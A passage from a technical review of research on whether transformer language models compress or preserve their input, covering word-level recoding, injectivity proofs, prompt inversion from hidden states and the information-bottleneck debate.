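If all six drops inside the word were complete and the tokens before it stayed equally readable, the score would be 6/9, or about 0.67. The penalty makes the method less likely to choose part of a word. For example, the loss of "n" and "ort" would lower the score for the sequence "he" + "astern".

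The score measures more than erasure. "Storm", which Llama 2 splits into two tokens, scored 0.716, among the highest in the Pile sample. Complete erasure inside a two-token word contributes only 2/5, or 0.4. By the formula, the rest must come from the tokens before "storm", which became easier to read between layers 1 and 9.

An algorithm divides a document into units by scoring every possible sequence, accepting the highest-scoring one and working down the ranking, skipping any sequence that overlaps one already accepted. In a passage about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, the top multi-token units were "dramatic", "twists" and "low bass". The researchers also ran the algorithm on 500 Wikipedia articles and collected the multi-token sequences it chose more than once. This gave 1,808 entries for Llama 2 and 892 for Llama 3.

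About 45% of the Llama 2 entries were words or names, compared with about 5% of the Llama 3 entries. Many of the others were phrases, such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income". Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 has less need for word-level units because its larger vocabulary already contains more whole words. The method found only 1.6% of the split words in the articles for Llama 2 and about 0.1% for Llama 3. Comparing layer 1 with layer 5, 13, 17 or 21 instead of layer 9 reduced the Llama 2 figure to 0.2% or 0.3%.

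As the paper acknowledges, there is no authoritative list of a model's internal units to check these entries against. The average drop across tens of thousands of words is much better evidence than the vocabulary the researchers derived from it.

### Discarded or recoded

Feucht and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the model turns tokens into word-level items. Under this interpretation, the model may discard the tokens, or it may replace the separate records of "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" with a single record of "northeastern", from which anyone who knows the tokenizer can work out all four.

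A linear probe could easily miss a record of the whole word. As long as the state has a direction that means "the previous token was 'he'", the probe can learn that direction from other words and apply it to "northeastern". Once the state has only a direction for "northeastern", the probe has to learn separately that "he" comes second to last in this word, which it cannot do if the word never occurs in its training data. The check on training frequencies does not rule this out, because it compared how often the sequences occurred, not how the model encoded them.

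Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether the model itself can use the state at the last token of a split word to recover the whole word. They took this state from Llama 2 7B and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. The new prompt did not contain the word's earlier tokens, so the model could use only that state and what it had learned in training. With states from layers 5 to 7, it produced the complete word 64% of the time. For example, from the state at "appiness", it could write all three tokens of "unhappiness", which are "un", "h" and "appiness".

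For 77.4% of the words, this worked with the state from at least one layer. Feucht and colleagues found erasure in Llama 2 7B, and the layers they measured include layers 5 to 7. So most split words can still be identified from the state after their tokens have become hard to read, which favours recoding over loss.

The remaining 22.6% are harder to interpret. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no internal entry for these words. Or the state might identify the word in a format the model cannot use as input, since the experiment feeds a middle-layer state into the bottom of the network.

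Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how the model builds the word-level state. They split words that normally have their own token and compared the resulting state with the one for the unsplit word. In Llama 2 7B, "po" + "or" produced a state close to the one for "poor", but "err" + "or" did not closely match "error". They then replaced the second-layer attention output at "or" in the "err" + "or" run with the one from the "po" + "or" run, and the later state moved towards "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, replacing this one vector closed 53% of the gap on average.

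Attention had therefore brought information about the first token to the second, where the feed-forward block combined it with the local token. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested. Most of this process took between 1 and 10 layers, and it was slowest in models that, like GPT-2, learn a separate vector for each position. Among the fifth of split words with the best matches, the model's top prediction for the next token was the same as for the unsplit word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the fifth with the worst matches. The study covers only words that also exist as single tokens, so it does not show that "northeastern" goes through the same process.

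Recoding could still lose some detail. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "cats" into pieces and checked which input embedding the state at the last piece resembled most. In layer 15, it was the original word's embedding more than 80% of the time. For misspelled words, it was the embedding of the correct spelling about 40% of the time. A model that gave "cats" and "ca" + "ts" exactly the same state would have discarded how the tokenizer split the word. An information bottleneck would also discard this if the same text follows either way.

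But two states with the same nearest embedding can still differ. In Busigin and Pinter's example, the model's predictions after "ad" + "vanced" were very close to those after "advanced". The KL divergence was 0.05 rather than zero, so the final states must differ.

The layer state also contains copies of the tokens at their own positions, where the drop is mild or absent. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) uses search to recover the exact prompt from the states of all positions at one layer. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) recovers nearly all content words from GPT-2's last layer, and most of its failures are on frequent function words.

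The recoded word does not fit neatly into either description of a transformer. It summarises the input, but the tokens can mostly be worked out from it, so the summary may lose little information. It also records the word the model has just read, several layers after the point where nostalgebraist thought a guess about the next token had replaced the input. Kaplan and colleagues found that the state resembles the current word less after about layer 15, and they suggest that it then shifts towards the next token.

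### How much of its input one layer preserves

A probe that predicts input tokens from a layer's output measures the combined effect of all the layers up to that point. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, instead measured how much of each layer's own input can be reconstructed from its output. They tested nine convolutional image classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50, but no transformers.

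A convolutional layer reads an image, or the output of the layer below, one small patch at a time. The researchers sampled 40,000 patches per layer to train a linear decoder that reconstructs a patch from the layer's output, and tested it on 8,000 others. They scored the result as

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the patches)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average patch scores 0. Xu and colleagues show that for a certain family of linear readers, usable information equals this R² multiplied by the total variance. The score is therefore a form of usable information that gives more weight to features that vary more. In the earlier example of a state that holds ±5 for number and ±1 for species, recovering only the number would score 25/26, or about 0.96, even though half the information is missing.

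Among layers that read patches larger than a single point, R² started close to 1 and ended between 0.1 and 0.4 in seven of the nine networks. It fell less in MobileNetV2, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose again in the last layer. The number of values a layer outputs, relative to the number of independent directions its input uses, predicted R² more consistently than depth did. Spiridonov and colleagues estimated the number of directions by counting those needed to explain 98% of the input's variance.

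Four layers of ResNet50 each turn 1,152 numbers into 128, a nominal ninefold reduction. In three of them, the input uses about seven times as many directions as the layer has outputs, and those layers scored between 0.38 and 0.52. In the fourth, the input uses only 3.5 times as many, and the layer scored 0.85. Layers whose inputs use no more directions than the layer has outputs scored close to 1 at any depth.

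The study also replaced each trained layer with a random one of the same shape. In 10 of 13 networks (the nine above and four trained on smaller images), the trained layers preserved less of their input on average than the random ones, but the average differences were small, from −0.10 to +0.04. Training a layer therefore changed its score much less than depth did. Giving a random layer the trained layer's sparsity (how rarely its outputs are active) lowered the score in all 13 networks, while giving it the main directions of the trained weights raised the score in 11.

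All these scores are lower bounds, because larger decoders recovered more from layers that narrow their input. But in 18 of 20 comparisons, using a larger decoder didn't change whether the trained or the random layer did better.

We can't assume that the decline with depth carries over to language models, because a transformer's residual stream has the same width at every layer and so does not force the narrowing that best predicted loss in these networks. The random layers are still a useful comparison for token probes, since a network's structure alone can make its input harder to read. Feucht and colleagues did not test an untrained Llama, but an untrained model has no information about which tokens form a word, so structure alone is unlikely to explain why the drop is so sharp at the ends of words and names.

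### What the final logits reveal about the input

If a model removed all information irrelevant to its answer, that information should be missing from its output. *What do your logits know?* tested this with three vision-language transformers (Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and LLaVA-7B), which read images as well as text. The researchers showed each model an image and asked it to say in one word whether the image contained a certain object. The answer needs only one bit, far less information than the image contains.

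One set of images showed artificial scenes of three to ten objects with known colours, shapes, sizes and materials. The researchers trained linear probes to read these properties from the states that produced the answer and from the logits for the answer. They varied the number of logits available to the probe, starting with just "Yes" and "No". The results for Qwen3-VL-8B were:

| What the probe reads | Colour of the object | Material of the object | Size of the object | Average error in the number of other objects |
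|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |
| The state at the best layer | 85% | 84% | 89% | 0.60 |
| 2 logits | 14% | 50% | 56% | 1.78 |
| As many logits as the model has layers | 84% | 62% | 73% | 1.51 |
| 15 times as many logits as layers | 85% | 82% | 87% | 0.84 |

The models have between 33 and 41 layers, so the last row corresponds to roughly 500 to 600 logits. From that many logits, a probe can read the object's colour, material and size almost as well as from the best state. It can read very little about the object from the two logits for the answer.

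Some of this information may come from the question instead of the image. A question about a "yellow sphere" gives both the colour and the shape. The researchers compared properties that the question mentioned with properties that it did not. The probes were more accurate on the mentioned properties, but they also did well on the unmentioned ones from half as many logits as layers. In a test on ordinary photographs, the probes predicted whether a person was present when the question was about something else. For Qwen3-VL-8B, their accuracy was 94% from the best state, 92% from about 13 times as many logits as layers, and 50% (chance) from two logits.

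Qwen's states clearly contain a lot that the answer does not need, but the paper's probes could not recover everything. On the best states, they identified the colours, sizes, materials and shapes of the other objects with between 65% and 87% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The paper therefore goes further than its results when it describes the residual stream as an "oracle" that retains all information about the scene. It also reports that the two answer logits reveal image noise with high accuracy, but for Qwen they reduced the average error in predicting the noise only from 1.00 to 0.78.

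Input details can reach the logits because each logit is a weighted sum of the final state's components. A probe on several hundred logits gets several hundred such sums. If a metal sphere makes the token "metal" slightly more probable than a rubber sphere does, the probe can detect the difference, even if "metal" and "rubber" are both far too improbable for the model to output.

Whether this counts as a failure to compress depends again on which output we consider. The material of the sphere is irrelevant to a yes-or-no answer. But the model was trained to give a probability to every token, and if the material changes those probabilities, it is relevant to that output. The paper notes that the right target is unclear for a general-purpose model, which has to be able to answer questions that nobody has asked yet.

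The final layers did not remove much of this detail. A middle layer usually gave the best results, but the paper reports that the last layer was typically comparable. The probes read the states at the position where the model produces its answer, so attention must have brought information about unrelated objects there from the image. The model may have done this to prepare for later tokens, or because the circuits that find the relevant object also copy other parts of the scene. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

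## Proofs that hidden states determine the whole input

A failed probe cannot show that a token has been lost in the strict sense, which would require two different inputs to produce exactly the same vector. A mathematical proof can settle whether this happens. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (October 2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved that a decoder-only transformer almost surely gives every prompt a different last-token state, so the map from prompts to states is injective.

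The theorem concerns a model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context length. Its initial parameters come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, which means that no single value has a positive probability. Training then takes any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. With probability one, any two different prompts s and s′ then satisfy

r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

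where θ stands for all the parameters and r is the token state at the last position after the final layer. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to the last-token state after every layer. It also covers earlier positions. Attention cannot look ahead, so the state at "dogs" in "The dogs sleep" is the last-token state of the prompt "The dogs", and it identifies the text up to that point.

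### Why collisions have probability zero

A collision is a pair of different prompts with exactly the same state. The proof concerns which parameter settings cause a collision between two given prompts, such as "The dogs sleep then" and "The cats sleep then".

Suppose a model has a single parameter w, and each state is one number. If the first prompt's state is w² and the second's is w + 2, they collide only at w = −1 and w = 2. A random draw from a Gaussian has zero probability of hitting either value. With many parameters, collisions can form curves or surfaces instead of isolated points, but these still have zero volume (measure zero), so a random draw also has zero probability of landing on them.

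The argument depends on the functions being real-analytic, meaning that near every point they equal a convergent power series. If such a function is zero throughout some region, it is zero everywhere. The squared distance between two last-token states is a real-analytic function of the parameters, because matrix multiplication, softmax, smooth activation functions and the usual normalization are all real-analytic, and so is any composition of them. The parameter settings where this distance is zero therefore either have measure zero or include every setting.

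One choice of weights that gives the two prompts different hidden states is enough to rule out the second case. The example prompts differ at the second token, so Nikolaou and colleagues would choose weights that make the last position attend almost entirely to the second position and copy information about its token. For prompts that differ at the last token, they choose weights that make the layers add nothing, so the hidden states differ because the embeddings do. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the set of weights for which at least one pair collides still has measure zero.

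Training could undo this if it moved many different starting points to parameter values that cause a collision. Suppose the loss is w²/2. Its slope at w is w, so a gradient step of size η moves w to (1 − η)w. With η = 1, every starting value moves to 0, so training would always produce a collision if w = 0 caused one. With η = 0.1, different starting values stay different. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that a gradient step on a transformer behaves like the η = 0.1 case almost everywhere. It can stretch or shrink a region of parameter space, but it does not reduce a region with volume to one without. The distribution of the parameters therefore still has a density after each step, whichever training examples the step uses.

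The guarantee holds after any finite number of training steps but not in the limit. In the example with η = 0.1, w approaches 0 but never reaches it. Training could similarly push two states arbitrarily close together without making them equal.

### Where real models depart from the assumptions

ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, is not real-analytic, so the proof does not cover transformers that use it. If the two states in the one-parameter model were max(0, w) and max(0, 2w), they would be equal for every negative w. Hidden states are less likely to collide in a real transformer with ReLU, because the residual stream carries information past the activation function. Von Strauss thinks a similar argument could be made for such models but does not develop it.

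Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and found that all use real-analytic activation functions. But several are mixture-of-experts models, which score a set of feed-forward blocks for each token and use only the highest-scoring ones. The selection changes abruptly when two scores cross, so these models are not real-analytic as a whole.

The proof also assumes exact real numbers. Computers store each parameter with a fixed number of bits, so the possible settings form a finite grid, and no distribution on a finite grid has a density. Von Strauss also says the proof doesn't cover low-precision training or gradient clipping, which scales down gradients that are too large. The theorem therefore describes an idealized version of the models people use, and whether the real ones behave the same way is an empirical question.

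### Billions of comparisons

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, the Pile and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion in all. They found no collisions in any layer of the six models they tested. These are the smallest distances between any two states in four models:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
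| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

All of these are far above 0.000001, the threshold below which the researchers would have counted a collision. Elsewhere the paper gives 1.274 for the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, so the exact figure for that layer is uncertain. The closest pairs they inspected in Llama and Mistral were Python snippets that differed only in extra line breaks at the end.

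Five billion pairs are a negligible fraction of all possible pairs, so the researchers also searched where a collision seemed most likely. They took the ten prompts whose states lay closest to those of other prompts and appended every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time. This gave about 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B, again without a collision.

Another of their tests bears more directly on the information bottleneck, which would merge contexts that predict the same next token. The researchers took 10,000 random passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". Llama-3.1-8B predicted "dog" every time, but its two closest final states were 6.2 apart. The model keeps these contexts well apart, although some of the distance may matter for its output. One passage might give "dog" a probability of 95% and another 99%,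 and a bottleneck could preserve that difference because it is part of the prediction.

### Growing distances and growing vectors

In the table, the smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B grows by a factor of 620 from the first layer to the last. Nikolaou and colleagues saw a similar rise in the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 families, and they conclude that deeper blocks sharpen the distinctions between prompts. But doubling the length of every vector would also double every distance, without making the distances any larger relative to the vectors' lengths.

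Von Strauss separated the two effects in Llama 3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. He measured the distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbour, took the 1st percentile of these distances, and divided it by the average length of the state vectors in that layer. The raw distances grew with depth, but the normalized ones stayed roughly stable, so most of the increase comes from longer vectors. His measure ignores the 1% of prompts with the closest neighbours, and those pairs may still move apart relative to vector length.

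He also divided the distance between two states by the number of tokens in which their prompts differ. In the last layer, the lowest values of this ratio tended to fall as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, so changing one token moves the state less in a long prompt. He saw no collisions at any of these lengths.

In a small experiment on GPT-2, Nikolaou and colleagues compared these distances with the intrinsic dimension of the states, an estimate of how many independent directions they vary in. Layers with a lower dimension tended to have larger distances between states, so layers that look geometrically compressed do not bring prompts closer together. But the researchers did not correct the distances for vector length, so differences in length may again explain much of the pattern.

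### SIPIT on a three-token vocabulary

An injective map has an inverse, but the theorem does not give a practical way to compute it. GPT-2 has about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, far too many to try. Nikolaou and colleagues avoid this search with an algorithm called SIPIT, which recovers the prompt one token at a time from the hidden states of all positions at one layer.

Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, the hidden prompt is "a b", and each state is a single number. SIPIT receives the states 0.2 and 0.1 and has a copy of the model. It runs the model on each candidate for the first position, then on each candidate for the second position with the first token already in place:

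| Candidate | State at position 1 | State at position 2, after "a" |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| b | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.9 | 0.8 |

At position 1, only "a" gives 0.2. At position 2, only "b" gives 0.1. The search takes at most three trials per position, or six in total, while a search over complete prompts would take up to nine. The difference grows quickly with prompt length. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary, SIPIT takes at most about a million trials.

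It usually tries far fewer tokens because it computes how the input embedding should change to bring the model's state closer to the target, and first tries tokens with embeddings in that direction. In tests on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it tried less than 0.25% of the vocabulary per token on average.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT on the smallest GPT-2 with 100 prompts of 20 tokens, of which 90 were ordinary sentences and 10 were random tokens. SIPIT recovered every prompt exactly, in 28 seconds on average, while trying candidate tokens in random order took more than an hour. It also recovered 50 prompts of 10 tokens without error from versions of Mistral and Llama with weights rounded to 4 bits.

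### What SIPIT does not test

SIPIT uses the state at every position, so its success does not by itself show that the last state contains the whole prompt. At each step it has already recovered the earlier tokens and only has to identify the current one. It would work equally well on a model without attention, where each state depends only on its own token and position, and the last state therefore contains nothing about the rest of the prompt.

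SIPIT's success therefore confirms that a layer's states preserve the input, but it barely tests the stronger claim that the last token's state alone does. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle and leave an efficient method to future work. Bell (2026) blurs this difference in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* by describing SIPIT as reconstructing the prompt from the last-token state.

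The obstacle is that the last state gives no obvious way to check a partial guess. With all the states, a correct first token can be confirmed by an exact match at position 1. The theorem guarantees an exact match at the last state for the complete prompt, but a guess with 19 of 20 tokens right need not produce a state close to the true one.

### Gradient-based inversion

In July 2026, Słowikowski and Majewski studied a slower way to recover 10-token prompts from GPT-2's last-layer states. Like SIPIT, their method is given the states of all positions and works from left to right. At each position, it starts from a vector in the embedding space and adjusts it step by step until the model's state matches the target. The resulting vector may not be the embedding of a real token, so the method then looks up the nearest tokens and runs the model on them, nearest first, until one reproduces the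 target state.

Słowikowski and Majewski's method recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. They attribute the gain to the larger number of candidates, but in another of their experiments, doubling the steps alone brought the figure to about 84%. On the same 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered everything and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with about 31 seconds for the more accurate version of their method.

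The failures occur because common words such as "the" and "of" have embeddings that lie close together, so the adjusted vector has to be very precise for the correct one to be nearest. In almost every case, the correct token was still high on the list of nearest tokens. The failures therefore reflect a limitation of the search and don't show that GPT-2 had lost the token.

The study's error measurements also provide some evidence about earlier tokens, which SIPIT's perfect record does not. When SIPIT chose the right tokens, the model reproduced the target states with a squared error of around 10⁻¹¹. After one wrong token, the error rose at that position and kept accumulating at later ones, until the totals for correct and incorrect prompts differed by about ten orders of magnitude. Without attention, a wrong token would affect only its own position, so the later states in GPT-2 clearly depend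 on earlier tokens, though this does not show that each state identifies the entire prefix.

### Why every layer contains H(X) bits

Let X be the prompt and T a state that determines it. The mutual information between them is

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

Once T is known, only one prompt is possible, so H(X|T) is zero and

I(X;T) = H(X)

T identifies X after every layer, so it contains all the information X has about the output, and I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). In a model that satisfies the theorem's assumptions, I(X;T) and I(T;Y) are therefore constant across layers, and strictly speaking, no layer loses information about the input.

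In the four-context example, an injective model never reaches the minimal sufficient statistic, which keeps only the first token. Once attention brings that token to the second position, later layers can shrink the trace of the second token but almost surely cannot remove it.

At a single position, only the first layer changes the amount of information the state carries about the input. In "The dogs sleep then", the state at "then" initially records only that token and its position, but after the first layer it determines the whole sentence so far. In an injective language model, the falling curves that Voita and colleagues found by clustering therefore cannot reflect a fall in mutual information, as the limits of clustering already suggested.

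The theorem rules out one version of the claim that transformers compress their input, but it does not support predictive space. It also holds before training, when the weights are random and the model cannot predict anything, so it is not evidence of what a model has learned. Because I(X;T) is the same in every layer and at every stage of training, researchers who study compression usually add noise to the states or sort them into bins before measuring it.

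### Finite precision and noise

A state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, and at 16 bits each it can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different values. A token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits to specify, so there are more possible prompts than states once prompts are longer than about 3,900 tokens. The model accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens. Some long prompts must therefore have identical last-token states, even though the theorem holds for the idealized model. Most token sequences of that length are gibberish, so this does not prove that any two real texts have the same state. The layer state has no such limit, because each additional token adds 4,096 more numbers.

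Von Strauss gives an exact rule for how much disturbance an injective map can tolerate. All states stay distinct if each moves by less than half the smallest distance between any two, but larger movements can make the closest pair identical. Based on the minimum distances from Nikolaou and colleagues, this tolerance is 0.0005 in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.31 in the last.

He then rounded the states themselves. He found no collisions with 8 bits per number, but with 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, mostly in the deeper layers. He set each layer's rounding step from its largest value, and he notes that outliers can make these steps coarser than necessary. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights. The two results are compatible because rounding the weights produces a slightly different model whose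 states can still differ by small amounts, while von Strauss's rounding removed those small differences from the states.

Bell tested whether noise could hide the prompt without ruining the prediction. He added Gaussian noise to the last-token state in a middle layer and had an attacker pick the right prompt from a list. None of the 1,536 noise distributions he tested gave both moderately good predictions and moderately good protection. In Mistral-7B, an attacker who looked for the nearest state succeeded 7% of the time against one noise design, compared with 93% to 95% against other designs with a similar effect on the predictions. But an attacker who knew the shape of the noise could discount the noisiest directions and was right every time.

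So some differences between prompts survive some disturbance. But picking one prompt from a list of 50,000, the size of Bell's larger lists, takes less than 16 bits of information, while specifying 32 arbitrary tokens from Mistral's vocabulary takes about 480. A noisy state can therefore contain enough information to identify a prompt from a list but far too little to reconstruct it.

### Reading the last state alone

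In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on how much text can be recovered from a single state. They trained a small network on 640,000 Wikipedia passages to convert one language model's last-token state into input embeddings for a second model, which then tried to reconstruct the original text.

For passages of 16 tokens, the system recovered about half of the words. Its ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words two texts share regardless of order, ranged from 0.45 to 0.64 depending on the models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell from about 0.60 for 8 tokens to 0.36 for 64. The system recovered the general topic much better than the wording. In one example, it reconstructed a list of submissions for the foreign-language Academy Award but changed the 37th awards to the 80th and 18 films to 14.

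The second model can guess some words from its own knowledge of Wikipedia. But when Zhao and colleagues trained the system on states paired with unrelated passages, its performance collapsed, so much of what it recovered came from the state. Recovery from Llama-3.1-8B was best around layers 10 to 15 of 32, but in Gemma-7B it was best at layer 26 of 28. So the amount of readable input does not always decline towards the output.

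According to the theorem, these states determine all 16 tokens, but the trained reader recovered only about half of them. A stronger reader or more training data might recover more. Scores rose with more data, although the gains were shrinking by 640,000 passages. The reader recovered what Xu and colleagues call usable information, and a proof of injectivity doesn't guarantee any minimum amount of it.

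### Whether the model uses the extra information

A state that identifies the whole prompt could keep most of the information about the prompt in directions that don't affect the prediction. Bell tested for this in the middle layers of ten models. For each model, he used gradients to find the 128 directions in which a small change to the state affects the loss most. He then compared the model's predictions after removing those directions with those after keeping only those directions.

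In Mistral-7B and two models with 14 billion parameters, removing these directions barely changed the next-token distribution, with a KL divergence from the original of 0.09 to 0.29 bits. Keeping only these directions gave a divergence of 7 to 14 bits. In GPT-2, removing them changed the distribution more than keeping only them did.

The directions most sensitive to small changes need not contribute most to the prediction, which may explain the surprising result for the larger models. The 128 directions are also only about 3% of a state in Mistral-7B, so keeping only them removes almost all of the state. For the larger models, Bell estimated the directions from just 200 examples, and different halves of the sample gave different directions. These measurements therefore do not cleanly divide the state into a part that predicts and a part that only stores the input.

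Bell also measured the distances between different prompts' states when only the 128 directions are kept. If those directions had no special connection to the differences between prompts, the distances should shrink to about √(128/d) of their original size, where d is the number of values in a state. For Mistral-7B, that is about 18%. The measured fractions in the ten models closely matched this formula. The differences that identify a prompt therefore seem to be spread across the whole state, including the directions to which the prediction is most sensitive.

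## Whether training compresses the input

If different prompts always produce different states, the mutual information between prompt and state stays constant, so training cannot compress the input in the strict sense. Yet several groups have found that estimates of this information rise and then fall during training. The dispute over what those estimates measure began with small classifiers and now extends to language models.

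### Fitting followed by compression

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small networks to sort 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits into two classes. The layers narrowed gradually from 12 units to 2. Each hidden unit applied tanh, which maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. To estimate how much information a layer held about the input and the label, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each unit's output fell into.

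They repeated this for 50 networks with different random starting weights. In the first few hundred passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the following thousands of passes, the layers lost information about the input and ended up close to the information curve.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase, compression, to the randomness of computing each training step's gradient from a small batch of examples. Early on, the gradients were mostly similar across batches. After about 350 passes through the data, the differences between them outweighed their average, and the weights began to wander at random while the error stayed low. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this wandering erases irrelevant detail, and believed it is largely why deep networks do not overfit. But when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, compression also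 removed information about the label.

*Learning is Forgetting* wrongly describes these results as coming from networks trained on the digit images of MNIST. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby used MNIST only to check the gradients. They found that the gradients changed from agreement to randomness there too, and inferred that compression would follow, but did not measure it.

### Saturated units and wide bins

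In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reproduced the result with the original code. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, the estimated information about the input rose throughout training, with no compression phase. They saw the same contrast in larger networks trained on MNIST, using a different estimator.

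A single unit shows how the activation function can produce this difference. Suppose its input is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. The unit multiplies the input by a weight w, which grows during training, and applies its activation function. An observer then sorts the outputs into bins 0.5 wide.

| Unit | Outputs for the four inputs | Bits in the exact outputs | Bits in the binned outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
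| tanh, w = 0.35 | −0.60, −0.34, 0.34, 0.60 | 2 | 2 |
| tanh, w = 2 | −0.999, −0.964, 0.964, 0.999 | 2 | 1 |
| ReLU, w = 0.2 | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| ReLU, w = 2 | 0, 0, 2, 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With tanh, the four outputs are always different, so they carry 2 bits. The larger weight pushes them towards −1 and 1, where they form two tight pairs. The bins are wider than the gap within each pair, so the estimate drops to 1 bit. Bins 0.01 wide would give 2 bits for both weights. ReLU does lose half a bit, because it maps both negative inputs to zero. This loss is the same for both weights, but the binned estimate rises as the larger weight spreads out the positive outputs.

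Saxe and colleagues analysed a similar one-unit model with a continuous input. With tanh and 30 bins, the estimate rose and then fell towards 1 bit as the weight grew. With ReLU, it kept rising.

The bins are used only to estimate information, and the next layer receives the exact outputs. If someone multiplies a layer's outputs by ten and divides the next layer's weights by ten, the network makes the same predictions, but the information estimated with fixed-width bins can increase. For this reason, Saxe and colleagues doubt that such estimates explain how well a network handles new data.

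If random wandering caused the compression, training on all the examples at once should reduce it, because this removes the differences between batches. But networks trained this way compressed about as much. Other networks generalized well without compressing, and some that compressed did not generalize well.

One experiment supports a narrower version of the claim that training compresses the input. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about that part, even though their total information about the input rose. This happened while the network was learning the task, with no separate compression phase afterwards.

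### Clusters in noisy networks

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues repeated the binned measurement on the original tanh network with progressively narrower bins. The estimates rose towards 12 bits, the amount needed to identify one of 4,096 patterns, and the compression phase gradually disappeared. The earlier curves therefore depended on bin width.

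Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to every hidden unit so that the mutual information could change during training. States closer together than the noise level are then hard to tell apart, both for the next layer and for an observer. A little noise did not harm performance on MNIST, where a network made about 50 errors both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05. At a standard deviation of 0.5, it made about 2,200.

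Their simplest example is one noisy tanh unit with four possible inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and 3 belongs to the other. The weight starts at zero, so all four outputs coincide. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart, and then the three from the same class come together again. The information the output carries about the input rises and then falls in two steps. If the three outputs merged completely, it would end at 0.81 bits, the entropy of the class.

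With noise added, the network of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby compressed its input, losing information about it as the internal states for inputs of the same class clustered together. Constraining the weight matrices to stay close to orthonormal (roughly, able to rotate a state but not to stretch it) prevented both the clustering and the compression. The constrained network reached 98% accuracy on new patterns, compared with 97% for the one that compressed. In the network that compressed, the error on new patterns began to rise late in training while two of its layers were still compressing.

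Goldfeld and colleagues also found compression in a linear network and in a small network with leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. Neither kind of unit saturates as tanh does, so saturation is only one way to produce clusters. Saxe and colleagues' result doesn't mean that compression requires saturation.

Binning also fails in the opposite direction when layers are wide. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST, two bins per unit were enough to tell nearly all of 10,000 images apart in every layer throughout training. The estimate therefore showed no compression, although images of the same digit had moved closer together in the last layers.

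### Where the dispute stands

Some later work supports the original claim despite these criticisms. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) includes a 2018 version of Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's paper whose abstract still reports two distinct phases. Spiridonov and colleagues report that later researchers found compression in ReLU networks when the input contained irrelevant information, and that Wickstrøm and colleagues found both phases in VGG16, a much larger image classifier.

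Other findings give less support to the claim that training compresses the input. *The learning phases in NN* (2022) cites a review in which Geiger considers the absence of compression more likely, and a study in which Lorenzen and colleagues observed compression consistently only in the output layer. Geiger also found, as Spiridonov and colleagues note, that the choice of estimator strongly affects the result.

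*How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) notes that much earlier work assumed compression helps, without having a valid bound on how many training examples it saves. The paper offers a first step towards such a bound.

Classifiers often bring inputs of the same class closer together, and researchers mainly disagree about when this happens and whether it helps. But we can't assume that language models behave the same way. *What do your logits know?* points out that the residual connections in transformers tend to inhibit compression. A next-token predictor also has to distinguish far more cases than a classifier with two or ten classes.

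### The soft-entropy estimator

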